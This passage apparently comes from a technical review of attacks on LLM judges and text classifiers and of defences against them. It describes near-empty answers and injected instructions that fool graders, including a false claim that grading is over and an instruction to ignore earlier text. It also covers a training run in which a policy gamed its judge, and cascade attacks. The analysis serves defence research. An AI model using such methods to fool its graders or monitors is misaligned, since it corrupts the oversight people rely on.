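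The table averages the published rates over the five collections. The column for all inputs includes the translations.

| Judge | All ten inputs | Punctuation or blank | English phrases | Highest single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 85.9% | 78.1% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 63.3% | 79.9% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 9.6% | 27.9% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 13.6% | 17.2% | 31.0% |
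| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 16.1% | 17.2% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 12.0% | 37.3% |

Llama-3-70B accepted most of these inputs whether or not they contained words, so persuasive phrasing can't fully explain why it accepted them. GPT-4o and o1 accepted the phrases about three times as often as punctuation. Adding one short word to one of the phrases cut GPT-4o's false positives on primary school arithmetic from 40.1% to 7.6%.

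These judges agreed closely with people on ordinary answers. The researchers had five people check 500 such answers and measured the judges' agreement with them using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.88, close to GPT-4o's 0.90. A developer who tested Qwen2.5-72B only on ordinary answers would have had little reason to expect it to accept a punctuation mark as a correct answer.

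Larger judges were not consistently harder to fool. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest of these inputs, but its kappa was only 0.10. False positives rose at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves, then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the submitted one. They saw Claude 4 do this occasionally.

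To test the idea, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the submitted answer and the reference. Qwen2.5-72B's false positives changed as follows:

| Questions | With the question | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Primary school arithmetic (GSM8K) | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| Secondary school mathematics (MATH) | 78.7% | 2.8% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Many subjects (Multi-subject RLVR) | 51.4% | 4.9% |
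| Open questions (NaturalReasoning) | 62.3% | 50.1% |

The first four rows fit the explanation well, but the last does not, so something else must have caused some judges to accept these inputs. If judges accept an answer because their own solution matches the reference, they should make this mistake most often on questions they can solve. Llama-3-70B probably couldn't solve most AIME problems, yet it accepted 89% of these inputs on the AIME, slightly more than on primary school arithmetic. Claude 4 also accepted far more on the AIME (28.2%) than on arithmetic (4.7%).

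The researchers trained a new judge from Qwen2.5-7B on 180,000 graded answers, 160,000 of them from an existing collection. For the other 20,000, they took the first sentence of a worked solution, which usually only introduces the problem, and labelled it incorrect. None of these sentences matched the ten test inputs.

The new judge accepted 0.1% of the test inputs, compared with 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. An earlier judge, trained from the same model on only the original 160,000 examples, accepted 1.1%, so most of the improvement came without the 20,000 extra examples. The extra examples made the most difference in the worst case, where the acceptance rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. The two trained judges also used a different prompt from the untrained one, so training may not explain the whole drop from 12.6% to 1.1%.

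The retrained judge still agreed closely with human graders, so it hadn't learned to reject everything. Its kappa with them was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the earlier trained judge and 0.80 for the untrained model. However, the test inputs were similar to the training examples, and the researchers leave open whether the judge would also resist empty phrases that usually appear at the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the work.

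*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) also reports that short token sequences can turn a judge's correct "no" into an incorrect "yes".

### Fifteen attacks compared

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents RobustJudge, a test suite with 15 attacks, eight defences and 13 judge models. It covers translation, summaries, code, logic, mathematics and general knowledge. For each question, a model wrote a deliberately bad answer, people confirmed that it was bad, and the attack was meant to make the judge rate that answer more highly or prefer it to the reference answer.

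Eight of the attacks follow a fixed procedure. Six of these add text, such as instructions to the judge, false reasoning in the answer's favour or a false claim that grading is over. Of the other two, one empties the answer and the other repeats it 128 times. The remaining seven attacks search for a better attack, some by rewriting the answer in response to the judge's feedback and others by optimising tokens, often on a different model.

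The most successful attack on the translation task combined several of the instruction-based methods. Li and colleagues report that it succeeded 94.6% of the time against judges that scored answers and 51.1% against judges that compared them. Both figures should be interpreted with caution.

The scoring measure tries to separate manipulation from real improvement. It takes the change in the judge's score (divided by 10) and subtracts the change in an automatic measure of quality:

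$$\text{adjusted change} = \frac{s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}}}{10} - (e_{\text{after}} - e_{\text{before}})$$

Here $s$ is the judge's score and $e$ is the automatic one. Any result above zero counts as a success. For example, a judge might give a translation 3 out of 10 both before and after the attack, while the automatic score drops from 0.40 to 0.36 because the added text isn't part of the translation. The adjusted change is then +0.04, so the attack counts as successful even though the judge's score didn't change. Some of the 94.6% may be cases like this.

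The comparison measure is how often the judge fails to choose the reference answer, over both orders. It includes failures that would have happened without the attack. A judge that always chose the first answer, for example, would fail 50% of the time with no attack. A rate of 51.1% therefore doesn't mean that the attack changed half the verdicts.

Meaningless tokens worked far less well than instructions in this test. For attacks that search a vocabulary or use a model's gradients, including the search by Raina and colleagues, the adjusted change was negative on average for all four judges, meaning that scores fell relative to the measured quality. Each search had a fixed budget, and a longer search might have worked better. Still, the high success rates in RobustJudge are mainly evidence about instructions and persuasive text.

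#### Differences between tasks

The next table averages the comparison measure over three attacks and four judges.

| Task | Judge failed to choose the reference |
|---|---|
| Summarising code | 74.0% |
| Summarising text | 69.6% |
| Writing code | 61.7% |
| Translating code | 44.9% |
| Translating text | 35.3% |
| Logic, mathematics and general knowledge | 28.3% to 30.9% |

Li and colleagues suggest that judges are easier to fool when quality is partly a matter of taste. This is plausible, since checking a number against a reference is easier than checking whether a summary is complete. But judges may also have preferred some of the bad summaries before the attack, for example if the reference was very short. The averages also hide large differences between judges. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B failed 6.8% of the time and Mistral-7B 60.0%.

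The researchers also asked one judge to pick the best of up to ten answers. The attacked answer won less often as the number of candidates grew, with the sharpest fall between two and three. This is weak evidence that adding candidates protects a judge, because even a judge choosing at random would pick the attacked answer 50% of the time from two candidates, 33% from three and 10% from ten.

#### Defences

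The researchers tested the defences on translation, where attacks succeeded about 60% of the time without a defence. The last column below shows the share of harmless answers that the first three defences let through and, for the other defences, how well they preserved the judge's ordinary scores.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Normal use preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Block improbable text | 27.7% | 43.3% |
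| Block text with an improbable passage | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Ask a language model to detect attacks | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Split the answer into different tokens | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Mark where the answer begins and ends | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Repeat the judge's instructions after the answer | 63.8% | 92.2% |
| Warn the judge about manipulation | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Separate instructions and answers with a fixed structure | 59.8% | 84.1% |

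The filters for improbable text did little or no better than blocking texts at random. Letting through a random 43.3% of all texts would cut the attack success rate from 59.7% to 25.9%, slightly lower than the 27.7% that the first filter achieved. The second filter was only about 2 points better than random blocking. The language model detector did distinguish attacks from harmless answers. It left 27.3% of attacks successful, while random blocking at the same rate would have left 39.8%.

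Splitting the answer into different tokens stopped the most attacks but distorted most ordinary scores. Marking the answer, repeating the instructions and warning the judge each let slightly more attacks succeed than using no defence. None of the attackers adapted to the defence, so one who did could probably succeed more often.

#### Judge models and a commercial platform

No type of judge was consistently robust. Seven attacks succeeded almost equally often, on average, against general models (75.6%) and models trained as judges (75.5%), but they raised the adjusted scores given by the trained judges about twice as much (2.8 points out of 10, against 1.3). Of the ten models, JudgeLM-13B, a trained judge, had the lowest attack success rate at 62.3%, compared with 76.7% for the 7-billion-parameter version. But the rate for the 13B model ranged from 27% to 96% depending on the attack. GPT-4o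 had the smallest average rise in adjusted score.

The team also tested two versions of PAI-Judge, a commercial grading service from Alibaba Cloud. Standard attacks barely changed the scores. Under an attack adapted to the platform, the basic version gave the same flawed answer average scores between about 3 and 8 out of 10, depending on the attack's configuration. On the more advanced version, some configurations raised the overall score to about 8, and others lowered it to about 1. Irrelevant text can therefore change the service's scores substantially, but the experiment used only one answer, so it does not establish how often an attacker would succeed.

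### The judge's prompt template

Li and colleagues compared three widely used templates for the judge's prompt on translation. The table shows how often each judge failed to choose the reference when the bad answer was written as if the grading had already finished. The last row is for a template the researchers optimised themselves.

| Template | OpenChat-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
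|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 12.9% | 5.0% | 37.5% | 6.7% |
| Arena-Hard | 3.3% | 39.2% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Google Vertex | 7.1% | 27.5% | 49.2% | 73.3% |
| Optimised | 14.2% | 2.5% | 14.2% | 1.7% |

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 papers, reports that the choice of template alone can shift robustness by up to 40 percentage points. This is close to the largest gap between the three existing templates averaged over three attacks, which was 41.7 points for Llama. For a single attack, Llama's failure rate ranged from 0% to 73%.

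Which template is safest depends on the judge and the attack, so an operator can't adopt one for every case. Arena-Hard was the best of the four for OpenChat and Llama and the worst for Qwen and Mistral. Mistral with Arena-Hard failed 96% of the time in this test but only 1.7% of the time when the bad answer came with false reasoning.

The researchers built their own template from Arena-Hard's, which they divided into six parts, including the judge's role, the grading criteria and whether the judge must write its own answer first. They changed one part at a time and kept the version that resisted the attack best. They did this using only Chinese-to-English translation with OpenChat as the judge, then tested the resulting template on other languages, judges and attacks.

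The new template helped Qwen and Mistral a great deal, but it did worse than two existing templates on OpenChat, the judge it was optimised for. Its average failure rate there over three attacks was 6.1%, compared with 2.1% for Arena-Hard and 3.1% for Google Vertex. These results don't fully support the paper's claim that the new template consistently beats the existing ones.

The optimised template asks the judge to solve the task before it reads the answers. This could help when the judge compares answers, because it can check them against its own solution. But if Zhao and colleagues are right that large judges go wrong by solving the question themselves, the same instruction could make a judge less accurate when it checks one answer against a reference, though neither team tested this.

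Whoever writes the grading criteria can also bias a judge. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ding and colleagues, who edited the criteria so that the judge still did well on a standard benchmark but became up to 9.5% less accurate about helpfulness and 27.9% less accurate about harmlessness in other areas. The edited criteria affected several judges in a similar way.

### Transfer between judges

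Raina and colleagues built attack phrases on FlanT5 and then tried them on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. They tested only scoring, because comparisons had already proved harder to attack. The phrase aimed at the continuity of replies raised scores strongly on every judge. Phrases aimed at overall quality transferred less well to the more powerful judges, and results on summaries were mixed. The abstract's claim that transferred phrases produce maximum scores whatever the text is true only for some combinations of phrase, judge and type of text.

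GPT-3.5 was sometimes easier to fool with a shorter phrase than with a longer one. The researchers suggest that the later words may fit quirks of FlanT5 that GPT-3.5 doesn't share. An attacker without access to the target might therefore do better by stopping the search early. With classifiers, however, stopping as soon as the label flips on the model used for the search can leave the target's label unchanged.

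Other studies disagree about how well optimised token sequences transfer. They transferred poorly in RobustJudge, but Al Masoud and colleagues report much higher transfer rates for JudgeDeceiver, an attack that Shi and colleagues published in 2024. Sequences built on Llama-3-8B succeeded 88% of the time against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% against GPT-4. JudgeDeceiver's search simulates the competing answers and favours natural-sounding text, which may explain part of the difference. Because the sequences sound natural, they may also work partly through their meaning.

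Plain instructions also transfer between models. According to the same review, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) found that attacks built on one open model succeeded 50% to 63% of the time on another. Average success rates were 50% to 68% against open models and 27% to 44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A committee of seven different models reduced success to between 10% and 19%, which suggests that the attacks rarely fooled most of the committee at once.

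Zhao and colleagues tested near-empty answers that did not require a search on a source model. One phrase came to dominate their failed training run because it fooled Qwen2.5-72B. The same phrase also fooled GPT-4o on 21% of primary school arithmetic questions and Claude 4 on 34% of AIME questions. Six similar phrases from a large collection of sentences fooled GPT-4o on 26% of the arithmetic questions on average, so a list of banned phrases would be easy to get around.

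Al Masoud and colleagues write that these inputs fool a range of judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 4, at rates of up to 80% to 90%. In Zhao and colleagues' main results, only open models reached such rates. The highest rates were 53.6% for GPT-4o and 57.7% for Claude 4.

### Judges that reason, and newer models

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a judge notices an empty answer when it has to explain its verdict. They asked four judges to reason step by step, sampled five verdicts and took the majority. The table averages false positives over all ten inputs and five collections of questions.

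| Judge | Immediate verdict | Reasoning and majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 41.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 40.4% |

Three of the judges improved, but all four still accepted at least 40% of responses that contained no answer. The fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted three times as many as before. On primary school arithmetic, its false acceptance rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%, possibly because reasoning led it to solve the problem and then approve its own solution.

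The test changed two things at once, so voting may have caused some of the harm. A majority vote makes the likelier verdict even more likely, so it reduces occasional errors but increases frequent ones. If a judge accepts an empty answer with probability 0.7 each time, the chance that at least three of five independent verdicts accept it is 84%. If the probability is 0.3, the chance falls to 16%.

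Models trained to reason had mixed results against these attacks. OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0% of near-empty answers on average, the lowest rate among the general-purpose judges in Zhao and colleagues' main test, but it accepted 17.6% of those given to arithmetic questions. In RobustJudge, attacks on gpt-oss-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, succeeded 92.1% of the time and raised its adjusted scores by an average of 2.6 points out of 10. One attack, an instruction to ignore earlier text, raised them by 8.6 points. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, showed no consistent advantage either.

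Attacks on GPT-5, which Li and colleagues don't class as a reasoning model, succeeded 82.8% of the time but raised scores by an average of only 1.2 points. Any positive adjusted change counts as a success, so the average rise is probably the better measure of the attacks' effect. These tests used mainly instructions and persuasive text, so they don't show whether reasoning helps against meaningless tokens.

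The newest judges in these experiments are GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B, both released in August 2025. All the judges in Al Masoud and colleagues' table of attacks also date from before 2026. The review describes a 2026 benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, on which powerful judges made errors more than half the time. Its designers built it to trigger biases, so that rate is little guide to how often judges err in ordinary grading.

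Hu and colleagues' test of Jev is the closest evidence from a newer system. Flawed arguments fooled Jev far more often than character edits did. But Jev was classifying short requests, and a frontier model that takes time to check an answer against a reference could be much harder to fool, or could fail in other ways.

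## Defences, tested and proved

### Adversarial training

Zhao and colleagues retrained their judge with examples labelled "incorrect", which taught it to reject empty answers. This is a simple case of adversarial training. Howe and colleagues studied the method on classifiers with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, built from two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The tasks included spotting spam, judging film reviews and choosing the more helpful of two replies.

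The main attacks added tokens to the end of a text. RandomToken made up to 1,280 random draws per text. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) starts with ten arbitrary tokens and uses the gradient to shortlist single-token swaps. It runs the model on 128 of them, keeps the best and repeats. BEAST needs no gradient and builds a 25-token suffix one token at a time. At each step, it extends the seven best suffixes in seven ways each, then keeps the best seven of the 49 results.

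Size alone did not reliably protect these classifiers. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost every text and the largest on fewer than 20%. But on spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews, but not on spam.

Adversarial training helped much more. The researchers applied it to the Pythia models and to Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. They also attacked the 14-billion-parameter classifier, but did not adversarially train it. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 attacked texts to a pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the clean data. Attacked texts made up 20% of the first round's training set and 80% from the fourth round on. The researchers also increased the attack's search from 8 steps to 64 during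 training, because weak attacks soon stopped working.

After five rounds, the success rate of new GCG attacks on the trained models fell from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but more total computation, because each round required more.

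The protection was much weaker when the attacker put the tokens somewhere else.

| Attack used in training | Attack used in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG at the end | BEAST at the end | Robustness carried over at every size |
| GCG at the end | GCG 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones gained slowly or stopped improving |
| GCG at the end | GCG at the start | No model was reliably robust |
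| RandomToken at the end | GCG at the end | Success fell from above 95% to below 75% on small models, and large ones benefited less |

The models may have learned to discount strange tokens only near the end of a text. An attacker who knows this can move the tokens to the front. The result for the start of the text is less certain than the others because it comes from a single random seed. Each change at the start forces the model to recompute everything that follows, so the search takes a lot of compute.

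#### Whether attackers or defenders gain more from computing power

Howe and colleagues also measured how attacks improve with more computation. They fitted a simple relationship between the success rate $\rho$ and the attacker's compute $\kappa$:

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = C\kappa^{a}$$

The left side is the odds of success, and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and the task. Suppose $a = 0.5$ and an attack succeeds 2% of the time. Quadrupling the compute doubles the odds and raises the success rate to about 4%, while reaching 50% takes about 2,400 times the original compute.

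The researchers then asked how much compute an attacker needs to keep succeeding on 2% of texts as the defender trains for longer. Each time the defender's compute doubled, the attacker needed more compute, but less than twice as much. Attacks therefore succeed more often if both sides double their compute. If the relationship were a square root, for example, a hundredfold increase in training would require the attacker to use only ten times as much compute.

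The balance shifted towards the defender as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually have the advantage if this continues, though they are extrapolating from models with at most about 12 billion parameters. The comparison also counts the attacker's compute for only one text. A defender trains the model once, while a spammer with a million emails has to run the attack a million times unless one suffix works on many of them.

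#### Weaker results against word swaps

In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, adversarial training of BERT hardly reduced the success of word-swap attacks. On sentences from film reviews, it lowered clean accuracy from 92.4% to 88.4%, but the success rate of TextFooler, a word-swap attack, fell only from 95.2% to 94.3%. The success rate of DeepWordBug, which adds typos, rose from 81.4% to 89.9%.

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), Turbal, Mazur and colleagues trained BERT on three datasets in turn, with attacked texts making up 10% of the training data. They then used A2T, an attack that uses gradients to choose synonyms.

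| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 78.1% | 75.8% | 30.6% | 33.9% |
| Political bias | 69.5% | 69.2% | 34.3% | 30.4% |
| Gender bias | 70.9% | 68.8% | 30.5% | 29.6% |

The paper describes the benefit of adversarial training as largest on the first dataset, hate speech, but in these results the attack succeeded more often on that dataset after training than before.

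At least two differences may explain why Howe and colleagues did so much better. They made new attacks in every round and used far more of them. Their attacks also left the original text intact, so a classifier could recover by ignoring the suffix. A word swap removes some of the evidence, and ignoring the new word doesn't bring it back.

Ordinary training can also make a model easier to attack, even when it improves accuracy. When Turbal and colleagues trained GPT-2 on a related dataset before fine-tuning it to detect gender bias, its average accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.1%, but the attack success rate also rose, from 39.7% to 47.8%.

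### Repairing the text

Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to undo the attack before the text reaches it. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* introduced ATINTER, a T5 language model that rewrites every incoming text. The researchers ran TextFooler on a training set and saved a copy of the text after every word swap. They then trained T5 to turn each copy back into the original and to leave unaltered texts as they were.

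| Texts | Clean accuracy without ATINTER | Clean accuracy with ATINTER | TextFooler success without ATINTER | TextFooler success with ATINTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST-2) | 92.4% | 92.0% | 95.2% | 76.0% |
| Film review sentences (MR) | 84.2% | 84.3% | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 83.5% | 83.0% | 98.9% | 83.9% |
| News topics | 94.9% | 94.7% | 81.8% | 27.0% |

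ATINTER barely changed clean accuracy, which is its main advantage over the other defences in the comparison. But its protection was strong only on news topics. Text length probably explains part of the difference, as it did with random noise. News texts averaged 44 words, compared with 9 for SST-2 sentences, so a rewriter could miss some of the altered words and still restore the label.

ATINTER was trained only on word swaps, but it also reduced the success rate of DeepWordBug, a typo-based attack, from 81.4% to 74.7% on SST-2 and from 61.1% to 50.3% on a news dataset.

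The rewriter trained on attacks against BERT also helped protect three related models, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ALBERT. It lowered TextFooler's success rate by 16.6 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by less than one point. An operator could therefore add the rewriter to a commercial classifier without retraining anything. However, TextFooler still succeeded on 75% to 82% of texts, so the defence was about as weak on these models as on BERT.

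Larger rewriters worked better. Averaged over five attacks on SST-2, the attack success rate was about 80% with no defence, 78% with a 60-million-parameter rewriter and 54% with a 3-billion-parameter one. The largest rewriter has roughly 27 times as many parameters as the BERT model it protects. Even the 220-million-parameter version took 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 milliseconds for a defence that retrains part of the classifier.

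#### Spelling correction

A spelling corrector is a simpler repair tool, which replaces each word missing from a dictionary with a similar word that fits the sentence. For example, it could turn "supreb" back into "superb" before the tokenizer splits the typo into fragments.

A spelling corrector can't repair a synonym swap, because the new word is already spelled correctly. It can also choose the wrong correction. "Suberb" is one letter away from both "superb" and "suburb", so the corrector has to choose from the context. In clean text, it may replace correct names, slang and technical terms that its dictionary lacks. An operator should therefore measure accuracy on clean text with the corrector switched on, as well as the number of typos it repairs.

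Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) excluded character edits from their *RTD-Guard* experiments, arguing that spell-checkers often filter them easily. That is plausible for random typos, but they did not test it against an attacker who chooses typos that the spell-checker gets wrong.

### Detecting altered text

RTD-Guard tries to detect word swaps instead of repairing them. It uses ELECTRA, a language model trained for replaced-token detection. In this training, a smaller model replaces some words in ordinary sentences with plausible alternatives, and ELECTRA learns to identify the replacements. Word-swap attacks also replace words, so Zhu and colleagues used ELECTRA without further training.

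The detector works in four steps:

1. ELECTRA estimates how likely each token is to be a replacement.
2. A program masks the five most suspicious tokens.
3. The classifier processes both the received text and the masked version.
4. The program flags the text if the classifier's confidence in its first answer changes too much.

The score is the squared change in the probability of the first answer:

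$$S = (p_{\text{received}} - p_{\text{masked}})^2$$

The default threshold of 0.09 corresponds to a change of 0.3 in probability. In one example, an attack made a classifier label a technology story as world news with 0.54 confidence. After masking, the classifier gave "technology" a probability of 0.96, so "world" could have at most 0.04. The score is therefore at least $(0.54 - 0.04)^2 = 0.25$, which is above the threshold, so the detector flags the text.

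Masking the words that look out of place changes the classifier's output less for most clean texts than for attacked ones, because in clean texts those words are often names or rare terms rather than the words that determine the label. Choosing which words to mask by their effect on the classifier works less well, because it may mask the words of praise in a clean review and cause a false alarm.

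The next table shows the share of attacked texts that the detector caught when set to flag 10% of clean texts. The last column gives the same share for a simpler filter that flags text to which GPT-2 assigns a low probability. BAE uses BERT to generate words that fit the sentence, and TF-adj is a version of TextFooler with stricter limits on grammar and meaning.

| Attack | RTD-Guard, news | RTD-Guard, film reviews | RTD-Guard, Yelp | Improbable-text filter, news |
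|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 97.5% | 98.5% | 99.1% | 69.5% |
| PWWS | 98.1% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 66.2% |
| BAE | 98.1% | 98.0% | 98.9% | 23.0% |
| TF-adj | 100% | 96.3% | 100% | 31.4% |

These detection rates are high, but a 10% false-alarm rate is a serious problem for a busy service. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages contain an attack. A detector that catches 98% of attacks flags 98 attacked messages and 990 clean ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are right. An operator who rejects every flagged message would block a tenth of the clean ones. Zhu and colleagues don't give the detection rate at a lower false-alarm rate such as 1%, which would be more useful for such a service.

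Checking 2,444 news texts took 35.3 seconds, compared with 8.9 seconds for running the classifier alone. This is much faster than the detectors that delete each word in turn, but it makes classification about four times slower. ELECTRA also works in only one language, so a service that receives texts in several languages would need a detector for each.

The improbable-text filter's poor results on BAE are consistent with a small check by Howe and colleagues, who used a language model to measure how improbable 21 texts were before and after BEAST added its suffix. A text's average improbability rose in 9 cases, and its most improbable passage became more improbable in only 2. BEAST draws its tokens from a language model, so its suffixes can be more probable than the text around them.

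### Relying on confidence

RTD-Guard checks for a change in confidence, but an operator can also use a confidence threshold as a defence. With Jev, a threshold would have caught most successful synonym swaps but not most flawed arguments.

Model cascades depend heavily on such a rule. A cascade first gives each request to a small language model, and a decision module (often another small language model) estimates how reliable the answer is. If the estimate is high enough, the cascade returns the answer. Otherwise it passes the request to a stronger model. Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, tested attacks that target the first model and the decision module together.

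Their attack adds a suffix with two parts. One part aims to make the cheap model answer wrongly, and the other aims to control the decision module. The search alternates between the two because changing one part also changes the text that both models receive. An attacker can use this in opposite ways:

- To cause errors, the attacker raises the decision module's estimate for a wrong answer, and the stronger model never receives the request.
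- To waste money, the attacker lowers the estimate, so the cascade calls the stronger model even for an easy request.

Across 33 cascades and nine datasets, the attacks reduced accuracy by up to 84.6%, increased token use by up to 148.9% and lengthened running time by up to 108.9%. These are the largest effects measured, so the effects on a typical cascade would probably be smaller.

The less often a cascade normally uses its stronger model, the more an attack can raise its cost. If the cheap model costs 1 unit per request, the stronger one costs 20, and 10% of ordinary requests reach the stronger model, the average cost is $1 + 0.1 \times 20 = 3$ units per request. An attack that sends every request on to the stronger model raises the average to 21 units, seven times as much.

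A strong final model alone therefore doesn't make a cascade robust. An operator could also send the stronger model a random sample of confident answers. This would reveal when many attacks were succeeding, but it would not stop every attack.

### Guarantees from random masking

The tests so far cover only the attacks that researchers tried. Certified robustness instead means a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit changes the label of a given text. One way to get such a proof is to hide most of the words at random, classify what is left, repeat this many times, and use the most common label.

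Consider a review of 50 words, with 10 visible in each sample. If an attacker replaces two words, the chance that a random sample hides both is

$$\frac{40}{50}\times\frac{39}{49} = 0.637$$

The first altered word falls in one of the 40 hidden positions with probability 40/50, and the second then does so with probability 39/49, so a sample hides both words 63.7% of the time. In those samples, the classifier receives the same input as it would without the attack, so its vote can't change. The attack can affect at most the other 36.3% of samples.

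In the worst case, all of those samples voted for the correct label before the attack and vote for one wrong label afterwards. If the correct label's original share of the votes is $p$, its share after the attack is at least $p - 0.363$. It keeps a majority if

$$p > 0.5 + 0.363 = 0.863$$

The proof requires no information about the classifier's layers or how the attacker chose the words, but it depends strongly on how many words the attacker may alter and how many the operator leaves visible.

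| Words altered | Vote share needed with 10 visible words | Vote share needed with 5 visible words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.863 | 0.692 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.776 |
| 4 | No guarantee possible | 0.853 |
| 6 | No guarantee possible | 0.987 |

Hiding more words strengthens the proof but makes the text harder to classify. A classifier may be able to identify the topic of a news story about football from five words, but it may misjudge a review if the five words it sees leave out the only expression of praise.

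SampleShielder, a related defence that removes random parts of a text and combines the predictions, gives some idea of this cost. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* reports that it lowered BERT's clean accuracy from 94.9% to 90.8% on news topics and from 92.4% to 76.8% on short film reviews. On MNLI, where the model compares two sentences, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 41.4%, which is too low for a robustness guarantee to be of much use, since guessing among the three labels would give about 33%.

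An operator also has to estimate the vote share from random samples, because 10 words can be chosen from 50 in about 10 billion ways. If 900 of 1,000 samples vote for one label, the operator can be 99% confident that the label's true share is at least about 0.875, which is enough for the guarantee against two altered words. With 90 votes out of 100, the lower limit is only about 0.81, too low for that guarantee. The guarantee therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and it can require a thousand runs of the model for every text.

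The attacker in this proof may replace any two words with anything, including misspellings and nonsense, but may not add or delete words, since that would shift the positions and change the samples.

Such a broad guarantee also covers edits that change the correct answer. If an attacker replaces "superb" with "dreadful", a classifier with this guarantee has to keep the label "positive", even though that label is now wrong. In practice, the filter receives only the altered text. If the vote share on that text is above 0.863, undoing any two replacements would not change the label, but the label may still be wrong.

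### Guarantees from bounds on the output

Another kind of proof involves calculating how far any allowed edit could move the margin. If the worst possible margin is above zero, no allowed edit can flip the label. The calculation is useful because there are too many combinations of edits to test. With eight permitted substitutes for each of 50 words, an attacker can produce $9^{50}$ texts, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$.

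Interval bound propagation covers all the allowed word substitutions at once. For each number in a word's vector, it records the lowest and highest values among the word and its substitutes. Suppose a toy classifier uses two-dimensional vectors $(x_1, x_2)$ and computes the margin as $3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.5$, and the attacker may replace "superb" with "excellent" or "grand".

| Input | Vector | Margin |
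|---|---|---|
| superb | (0.8, 0.2) | 1.5 |
| excellent | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.7 |
| grand | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.8 |
| Worst point within the intervals | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.4 |

The first number lies between 0.5 and 0.8, and the second between 0.1 and 0.3. The margin is smallest when the first number is 0.5 and the second is 0.3. Even then it is 0.4, which is above zero, so neither substitute can flip the label.

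No real word sits at (0.5, 0.3), so the calculated worst-case margin is lower than that of any real word. If the formula ended in −1.0 instead of −0.5, the real words would still have positive margins of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.3, but the worst point would have a margin of −0.1. The proof would then fail even though no allowed swap would change the label. In a network with many layers, each layer's intervals are calculated from the previous layer's, and the extra width can build up until the final intervals are too wide to prove anything.

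Developers therefore train models to keep the intervals narrow, which can lower accuracy. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) compared this method with several others on BiLSTMs (two-way LSTMs) and CNNs. Interval training lowered a CNN's clean accuracy on film reviews from 89.7% to 81.7%, and a BiLSTM's accuracy at sorting questions by topic from 74.7% to 54.3%.

#### Limiting slope and curvature

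S-GBT stands for smooth growth bound tensor. It extends an earlier method from the same group, GBM, which limits how quickly the model's output can change as its input changes. S-GBT also limits how quickly that rate of change can itself vary, or in other words how curved the output is. During training, the method adds both limits to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \beta\sum M + \gamma\sum T$$

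$M$ contains the limits on the slopes, $T$ contains the limits on the curvature, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much each matters. If an edit moves the input by $\delta$, the paper proves that each output changes by at most

$$\sum_j M_j|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k}T_{jk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

The inequality is correct, but its second term is positive and so only loosens the guarantee. $M$ already limits the slope everywhere in the permitted region, so the first term alone is a valid limit as long as the straight line from the original input to the altered one stays inside that region. Knowing the curvature would help if the formula used the model's actual slope at the original text instead of $M$.

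For example, with a single input number, $M = 2$, $T = 1$ and $\delta = 0.4$, the slope at the original text might be only 0.5.

| Calculation | Limit on the change |
|---|---|
| Largest slope only | 2 × 0.4 = 0.80 |
| Largest slope plus curvature, as in S-GBT | 0.80 + ½ × 1 × 0.4² = 0.88 |
| Actual slope plus curvature | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.08 = 0.28 |

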